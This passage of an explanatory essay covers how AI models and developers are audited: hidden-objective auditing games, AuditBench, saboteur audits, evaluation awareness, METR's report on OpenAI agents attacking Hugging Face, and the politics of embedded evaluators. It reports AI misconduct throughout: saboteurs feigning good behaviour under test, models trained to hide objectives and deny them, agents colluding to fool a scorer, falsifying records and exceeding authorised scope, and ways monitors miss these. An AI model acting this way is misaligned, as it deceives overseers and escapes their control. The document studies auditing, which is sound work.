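| it has a stable disposition to be honest | Honest conduct in many varied situations, including some where honesty is costly | The model may act differently in situations nobody tried |
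| something inside it represents honesty and causes its honest answers | Researchers alter an internal pattern and the model's honesty changes as they predicted | A pattern can accompany honest answers without causing them |
| it sincerely reports that it values honesty | The model describes itself correctly when researchers already know the truth | Training can teach a model what to say about itself |

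A model could meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, it might be reliably honest but explain its honesty incorrectly, as people sometimes do.

Most tests measure behavior, which can fit more than one motive, as it did for the director of Millbrook Pantry. A model that values only high marks from its developer will still give honest answers whenever the developer rewards honesty.

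Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. These Anthropic researchers trained versions of Claude to sabotage the company. In one test, a simulated employee claimed emergency authority and ordered a saboteur to release another AI model outside Anthropic. The saboteur checked, found that the authority did not exist, and refused. A well-behaved model would also have refused, so an auditor who saw only the refusal would have recorded a pass. But the saboteur wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic, and that if this was a test, refusing might "build trust" and earn it more freedom for sabotage later.

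### Values in ordinary conversations

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied how Claude behaves with real users. They took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to make a judgement rather than just state facts. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude itself read the conversations and label any value that seemed to influence an answer. For example, if a user complained that their job didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". Human reviewers judged the labels accurate 98.8% of the time.

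The researchers found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). The most common values varied least from one task to another. Other values depended heavily on the subject, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

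The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defined human values as "transcending specific actions and situations", and Huang and colleagues suggest that Claude's common, stable values may guide it in a similar way. This stability is good evidence that Claude is disposed to act on these values, but poor evidence of why, because a model whose only aim was high ratings would also be helpful and thorough.

The disagreements are more informative. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, typically when users expressed values such as "rule-breaking" or "moral nihilism". A model whose only aim was to please the user would have gone along. But Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, so a model whose aim was to win its developer's approval would also have resisted.

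Huang and colleagues define a value by patterns in Claude's responses, and write that conversations alone can't fully determine its underlying values. They also acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness in its own conversations. But Claude had less reason to suspect that it was being examined than it would in a test, because the requests came from people who wanted help.

### A hidden objective planted on purpose

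To test whether an audit can find a hidden aim, researchers need a model whose hidden aim they already know. In an auditing game, one group builds a problem into a model and another tries to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

A reward model is an AI model that scores a chatbot's answers during training. Reward models make mistakes, so an answer can score well without being good. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit those mistakes, then trained it to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of people investigated the model, and three found its hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

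That is encouraging, but four teams are too few to estimate how often auditors would succeed. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The same people also can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

Success depends partly on what the auditors can inspect. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another game, by Taylor and colleagues, in which the auditors had to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Black-box access, meaning access to a model's outputs but not its internal workings, was not enough to identify them.

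Auditors with fuller access can use interpretability tools, which examine the calculations inside a model. A language model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, and transforms these in stages to predict what comes next. People can't interpret these numbers directly, but a separate program called a sparse autoencoder can learn to break them down into "features", many of which respond to a recognisable subject. One feature might respond to recipes and another to criticism of governments. If a feature for flattery is active while a model reviews a business plan, the auditor has a reason to check whether the review is flattering.

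An active internal feature doesn't prove much by itself. A feature for deception might be active because the model is reading a detective story. To test whether a feature causes a behaviour, researchers can strengthen or weaken it (called "steering") and see whether the behaviour changes.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a follow-up in which AI agents replaced the human teams. Each agent could talk to the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. The search and the interpretability tools were key to succeeding in the audit. In one example, an agent used interpretability to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model.

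A single agent solved the game of Marks and colleagues in 13% of attempts, partly because agents kept pursuing their first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Anthropic had used the game while developing the agents, so these figures may be too favourable. Searching the training data might also help less in a real audit, because an aim that emerges by accident may have no obvious source there, whereas researchers who plant an aim have to put something in the data to produce it.

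Anthropic later recreated Marks and colleagues' model using Llama 3.3, a model whose internals anyone can inspect. Simple black-box methods failed to find its hidden objective. A feature related to reinforcement learning (training by reward) was active when the model exploited the reward model's mistakes. This clue makes sense to someone who already knows the objective, but Anthropic was unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't.

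### AuditBench

Testing auditing tools on one planted objective can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and others give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of teaching it (example conversations or documents describing it) with two methods of training the model not to confess.

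An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any of the ten was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and every set of tools:

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue pieces of text | about 35% |
| The same, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
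| Chat, plus having the model write a user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus giving the model the first words of its answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools worked without examining the model's internals. The helper made the difference because the investigator rarely used the tools well by itself. When the investigator could have the model continue pieces of text, it made two-thirds of its attempts without doing so.

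Interpretability helped with some models. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator identified this in one of 16 attempts on the easiest version to audit. With a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in eight of 16. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with each of two black-box tools that used a helper.

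Each tool's usefulness depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, nine of the 12 added tools made results worse than chat alone, and none improved them by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which type a future model with a hidden aim would most resemble.

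Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what an investigator achieves with it the "tool-to-agent gap". In one case, some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. The sparse autoencoder revealed features about the format of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's reports described a model growing steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear.

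The experiment also gives auditors reason to doubt both a model's denials and its confessions. Before they were trained not to confess, many models readily admitted their hidden behaviour when asked, so they could apparently describe it. After that training they seldom admitted it, although the behaviour remained. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to misconduct they had not been trained in.

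Like the game of Marks and colleagues, AuditBench tests whether an investigator can find behaviours that researchers planted. The investigator also knew that every model was hiding something. A real auditor doesn't know that, and has no list of planted behaviours to show when the search is complete. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours planted by their narrow training may leave clearer traces than an aim that develops gradually during ordinary training. Because every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, the benchmark can't measure how often an investigator would report one in a model that has none.

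### Telling saboteurs from innocent models

Treutlein and colleagues included innocent models in their test, giving an auditor five versions of Claude, three trained to sabotage Anthropic and two not. The auditor was Sam Bowman, a co-author who does the same job in Anthropic's real pre-release audits. To simulate such an audit, the researchers first used Petri to produce about 2,100 test transcripts for each model. Bowman classified all five models correctly within two hours. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each innocent model.

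Coin tosses would classify all five models correctly about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But Petri alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when it averaged scores and summarised thousands of conversations. Bowman found the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Those two models' average scores looked much like those of the innocent models, which also behaved erratically at times.

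This is the best evidence for optimism about such audits. Anthropic used nearly the same procedure as in a real audit, and the auditor did not know the answers and could have accused an innocent model. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the procedure would probably detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company.

An important limit is that the saboteurs acted openly. The researchers had not trained them to hide from an audit, and some stated their intentions in writing. Treutlein and colleagues suggest repeating the game with models that sabotage more subtly, conceal their aims or recognise when they are being tested.

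### When a model suspects a test

Current models often recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic found signs of this inside the model in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The model's written comments about being in a test also rose by about 30% compared with Claude Opus 4.6, though Anthropic attributed this more to more frequent refusals and their wording than to a large change in the model's reasoning.

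The system cards for other models released in 2026 contain similar warnings:

- Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so, according to a passage quoted by thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*.
- Opus 4.8 gave "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness", according to Anthropic.
- For Mythos 5, Anthropic described the rates of evaluation awareness as significant, and the awareness as "not always verbalized".
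- Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, according to Anthropic.

A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will pass about as often as one that always behaves well. By the probability calculation for Millbrook Pantry, a pass is then almost no help in telling the two apart. Evaluation awareness therefore makes a pass less informative, but it isn't a reason to fail the model, which might have behaved just as well if it hadn't recognised the test.

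An auditor could compare how a model behaves in transcripts with and without signs that it suspects a test, but those transcripts also involve different scenarios. Mythos Preview voiced its suspicions most clearly in the most extreme scenarios, such as one in which it learned that a misaligned AI had stolen it. A model might behave differently there because the situation was extreme, whether or not it suspected a test. A better method would be to run the same scenario twice, once normally and once with steering to weaken the internal signs of suspicion. If the model behaved just as well both times, its good conduct would be less likely to depend on recognising the test.

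*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of Anthropic's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify. According to the post, reading a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down, Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness, and AI evaluators from the same family as the model may agree because they share assumptions. The post doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

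Anthropic's own results provide evidence for the first objection. *Section 4a*, from the same outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that interpretability tools regularly found signs of concealment and rule-breaking while the model was misbehaving, even when its written reasoning showed none. An optimist can answer that Anthropic found these signs because it had a second method. Reading the reasoning and examining the activations have different weaknesses, so a model would have to evade both.

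The blogger thezvi agrees with Anthropic that awareness of being tested isn't distorting the results much yet, but expects later models to recognise tests better and mention it less. If that happens, fewer comments about tests would look like progress on a system card while the problem got worse.

### Inferring motives from the Hugging Face transcripts

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while they were supposed to be working separately on a test of hacking skills. Afterwards OpenAI gave outside researchers access to about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. Their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

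Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board they were not supposed to have, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They believed that an automated scorer would check whether they had used the permitted method, and they wanted to fool it.

METR concluded that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, though stealing the answers would be the more obvious motive. The agents already had a way to produce the required answers and worried about getting caught using it, so stolen answers would have been of limited use. This argument is stronger than a quotation from any one agent because it rests on what the agents had and lacked.

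METR also had AI analysts examine the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping other agents. The categories overlap, so the counts don't show which motive mattered most. When an analyst chose a primary motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

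Some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would normally have little reason to do this, but many of these agents thought the scorer would fail them anyway, which makes the experiments weaker evidence of concern for the group. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An OpenAI researcher also noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. That might explain where their cooperation came from, but it wouldn't make the motive less real, because everything a model values comes from its training in some way.

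The doubts the agents expressed had little effect on what they did. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". METR found agents that questioned whether the attack was ethical and one that decided to stay out of it. But of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. An auditor looking for stable dispositions should give that figure more weight than the written doubts.

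There is some reason to believe what the agents wrote about their aims. They tried to doctor the records of their actions but showed little interest in doctoring their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it, so their reasoning may be more candid. Training models on their written reasoning would also give them a reason to make it look good, and OpenAI tries to avoid doing this. However, this kind of evidence may become less useful. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor.

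METR's reading of the transcripts had weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the attacking agents. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive, and when METR asked for a second analysis, another copy responded that the first might have exaggerated the problem. METR saw no specific instance of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analyses but could not rule it out. About 7% of the transcripts also contained some actions that the agents had falsified. These looked like small trials, but METR could not rule out having missed subtler cases.

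METR could be fairly confident that the agents knew they were exceeding their instructions, because both the agents' words and the task rules showed this. It had less evidence about why each agent joined, and did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can act on a test result without determining the model's motives. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI had authorised.

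The model may have had an aim that conflicted with its instructions, or it may have misjudged its limits. The difference hardly mattered for the decision about release, since users would face the same conduct either way, but it matters more for fixing the model. Clearer instructions might help a model that misunderstands its limits. They would do little for one that understands them and exceeds them anyway, as the agents at Hugging Face did.

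Evaluation awareness also casts less doubt on a bad result than on a good one. A model that suspects a test usually has more reason to stay within its limits, so its suspicion can't easily explain why it exceeded them. An artificial scenario might still provoke conduct that real users would never see, and OpenAI would need to check for that. But if GPT-6.1 Astra had stayed within its limits in every test, OpenAI would have had to ask whether it would also stay within them when it didn't suspect a test.

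## Audits of AI developers

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on experimental models during one of OpenAI's own tests. An auditor who examined only OpenAI's released products would have had no reason to look at those models or that test. Auditors also have to examine the company itself to find out whether it reports test results honestly, protects its models from theft and acts on warnings, because testing a model can't show any of this.

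*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors with access to confidential information check what leading developers claim about safety and security. The auditors would also judge each developer's practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which evaluate AI models, so they know the practical difficulties but may also gain from more auditing.

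### What auditors examine

An auditor of an AI developer would look at its security controls, its testing records, the models its staff use internally, and how managers decide what is safe. On each subject, a developer can make claims about process, which records can support or refute. It can also make claims about commitment or culture, which an auditor can only infer. For example:

| Subject | Claim about process | Claim about commitment or culture |
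|---|---|---|
| Security controls | Only listed employees can copy the model | Managers take security seriously |
| Testing records | The company ran the tests it reported, on the model it released | The company wanted to find problems |
| Internal deployment | Monitoring covers every agent that staff use | Staff would switch off a useful agent that worried them |
| Safety decisions | The safety committee approved the release before launch | The committee would have refused if the model were dangerous |

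A committee that approves every release may have followed its procedure perfectly. To learn whether it would ever refuse one, the auditor needs cases in which the evidence was worrying and a delay would have been expensive. If no such case has arisen, the committee's willingness to refuse is untested.

Brundage and colleagues warn against treating a partial check as a check of the whole company, a mistake they call an "abstraction error". A sound test of one model, for example, doesn't reveal whether the company trains others in secret.

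### Four levels of assurance

To make clear how much an audit can rule out, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The access in each row of this table adds to the access above it:

| Level | Length | Main access | What auditors can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, without its internal workings; some internal documents; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
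| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Parts of the model's internal workings; samples of logs; records of decisions and past incidents; staff from several departments | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; any decision or process; internal messages about safety and security | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
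| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several separately chosen teams with full access; tamper-evident logs; inspections at short notice | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. They might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they would repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. These checks could reveal that the company was careless or published only its favourable results. But auditors at this level still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them.

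AAL-3 auditors could uncover most concealment, including a large training run that the company had not disclosed. They would compare the computing power the company used with the work it declared. Even so, Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical outsider would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were extremely high.

The conclusion of an AAL-4 audit is meant to hold even if a well-funded company does everything it can to cheat. Auditors would therefore avoid relying on records the company could secretly alter. Computer hardware would help confirm what ran on it, separate teams would check the same claims, and employees could earn a bounty for reporting undeclared computing power. Brundage and colleagues compare this to verifying an arms control treaty, and suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with safety standards.

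Even an AAL-4 audit could establish only that a company kept its promises, not why.

The two highest levels were not feasible when the paper appeared in January. It suggested that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It estimated, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

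### The White House accord and state laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and one page long, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to have controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive their reports.

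The outsider assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is close to a mechanism review, so a company with modest controls that all work could get a good report.

The accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Each company can therefore choose a different evaluator and agree on different terms, which makes it hard to compare results across companies.

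Some states have gone further than a voluntary accord. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and California has taken up bills on outside verification (SB 813) and the regulation of AI auditors (AB 1405). Some members of Congress have proposed compulsory independent security audits for the developers of the most powerful models, according to *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times. A legal duty stops a company from declining an audit, but the company may still be able to pick a lenient auditor unless the law also controls who chooses the auditor.

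### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the commitment on 12 September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would match it with "employee-like access".

Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of consulting firm Accenture, would lead its first partnership. Faculty will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic also expects embedded evaluators to watch models during training, follow release decisions, speak directly to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. They can report incidents, but Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report it. The deal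 is not exclusive, and Anthropic has promised to add other evaluators.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months |
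| METR | Misconduct in OpenAI's largest training run based on rewards | One training run, although METR sets its own priorities within it |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of tests that OpenAI runs after training | Six weeks, with no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

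OpenAI and METR also intend to carry out a second, broader study of the company's monitoring, but have not agreed its scope.

These projects are useful, but they fall well short of what Altman promised. thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The closest is a second Transluce study, planned for early 2027, which would examine how test results affect decisions to release models.

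Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected in comments to NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). The scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues places access to internal messages at AAL-3, but interviews across several departments at the lower AAL-2.

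OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Evaluators may also ask to speak to employees OpenAI hasn't already approved.

### Who picks the witnesses

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows why control over interviews matters. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and agrees on which models, periods and questions Apollo may study. If another employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation.

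Suppose 200 people work on a model and ten of them know that managers skipped an important test. An evaluator who interviews 20 people at random has about a 66% chance of meeting at least one of the ten. If the company picks the 20 and leaves out those ten, the chance is zero. OpenAI may not intend to do this, but Apollo's readers can't tell whether a list of interviewees was chosen for expertise or to exclude people who know about problems.

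Even if an employee tells Apollo about a skipped test, Apollo can publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that some information was missing, but they might not know what it was.

OpenAI can also withhold information or ask Apollo to remove it from a report, but has agreed not to do so just because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are better than those for a pilot that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research ran at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. In that pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story published by CNA. OpenAI could remove sensitive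 details, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

Developers have some good reasons to limit access. Reuters reported that AI companies fear evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals. The risk is greater when one evaluator works for several companies, as Accenture expects to. Brundage and colleagues add that leaked details could help thieves or saboteurs, and privacy law and export controls restrict who may see certain data.

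These reasons mostly justify controlling what leaves the building. In the summer pilot, the two researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. If someone is already trusted with source code under those conditions, letting them speak to one more engineer usually adds little risk. Wider conversations might still reveal secrets unrelated to safety, but a confidentiality agreement could cover those too.

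When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may. This would discourage such refusals, but someone would have to decide which reasons are good. They suggest independent mediation for these disputes.

### Who pays, and what else they sell

Embedded evaluators face the same pressure as other auditors whom their clients choose and pay. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, though it says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* (AFP, The Straits Times). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the most demanding audits cost several million dollars a year, so lack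 of money probably won't limit Accenture's evaluation.

Accenture also has other business with Anthropic, and earns money by helping companies and governments use AI. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make an embedded evaluator "meaningfully independent". They said AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, it should have no other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture's other business with Anthropic seems to conflict with the second condition, unless it is too small to count as significant.

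Direct payment by Anthropic doesn't break the third condition, provided the fee is the same whatever Accenture finds. But an evaluator can still worry about losing the next contract if its report is harsh. Financial regulators often look closely at auditors who get more than 10% or 15% of their fees from one client. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's fees would probably be far below that level, but they could be a large share of income for Faculty, which leads the work.

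METR avoids this problem by refusing money from AI companies and their executives. Anthropic has been in talks with METR about taking part in its programme, with METR using its own funds. But METR depends on developers for access, and a company can decline to invite it back. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Those ties affect how independent METR appears, but they don't show that it has ever softened a finding.

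OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that hopes to be bought has a strong reason to please the buyer, so the refusal is some evidence of independence. However, thezvi thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work for OpenAI, since its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers.

### Licensed verification organisations

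One proposed remedy is for a government to license private organisations to inspect AI developers, and to revoke the licences of those that do it badly. Supporters argue that governments lack the staff and speed to inspect the most advanced models themselves, and that unlicensed evaluators are accountable to nobody. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar system, in which auditors would be accredited and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" could revoke their accreditation. The government would approve the non-profit's standards.

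Critics point to credit rating agencies, which also had official recognition. Bond issuers chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. AI developers could likewise choose the most lenient licensed verifier. The licence might even make matters worse, because the public would trust a weak verdict more if it had official backing.

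This objection is strong when developers choose and pay their verifiers, but much weaker when they don't. A licensing body could assign verifiers at random and pay them from a common pool, as in the Gujarat experiment, which made auditors' reports far more accurate. But it would have trouble finding enough auditors, because few people have the necessary skills and many of them own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other specialists who hold shares help if they disclose them.

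### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees who feel free to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says an internal investigation found that three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It says the breach went beyond what the three had described in a public letter. OpenAI denies firing them for raising safety concerns and says it has never fired anyone for that.

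The researchers dispute this. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes posts in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

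Both accounts involve what the researchers told outsiders, but they disagree about whether it broke the rules and whether that was why OpenAI acted. An independent reviewer could test OpenAI's account by reading the investigation file and the messages in question, and by checking how OpenAI treated other employees who had shared similar information but had not criticised the company. If OpenAI only warned those employees, its explanation would look weaker.

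Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, but the new assignment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. The dismissals could also make audits less reliable, whatever OpenAI's motive was. An engineer who believes that Korbak lost his job for talking to METR may say less in the next interview, and the evaluator could mistake that silence for a lack of problems.

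### California's allegation about OpenAI's culture

On 16 November, the day OpenAI signed with its four evaluators, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. He alleges that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability, and that this led predictably to the attack on Hugging Face. He also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its safeguards. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged practices, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

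No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem "that's been identified by every major AI lab". He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

Some parts of the claim about culture are easier to test than others. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Emails and bug reports from before July could show who knew about the flaws and when, and whether anyone proposed a fix. If managers rejected a fix because it would delay a launch, that would be direct evidence that they put speed first in one decision.

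To show a culture, the state would need a fair sample of such decisions, as an auditor would have at Wells Fargo. It could count how often, in the year before the attack, managers agreed to safety staff's requests for a delay, more monitoring or a safer test. A low rate would support Bonta's case, particularly if managers granted minor requests and refused major ones. OpenAI could answer with cases where it had accepted a major delay. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is one, but that came after the attack, when regulators and the public were already watching, so it is weaker evidence of the culture before then.

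Bonta's office also says that the attack was one of at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped control or attacked computer systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how hard it looked for incidents. A company that never checks its logs could report none. Comparing OpenAI with other developers would help to test Pusateri's reply, if all of them used the same definition of an incident and searched equally thoroughly. Similar rates would weaken the claim that OpenAI's culture is unusual, although the whole industry might be putting growth first.

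The state has had trouble getting this evidence. It alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). This is the state's account, and companies often resist broad requests for reasons other than guilt. If the case goes ahead, the court can order OpenAI to hand over internal messages that none of its embedded evaluators are allowed to read.
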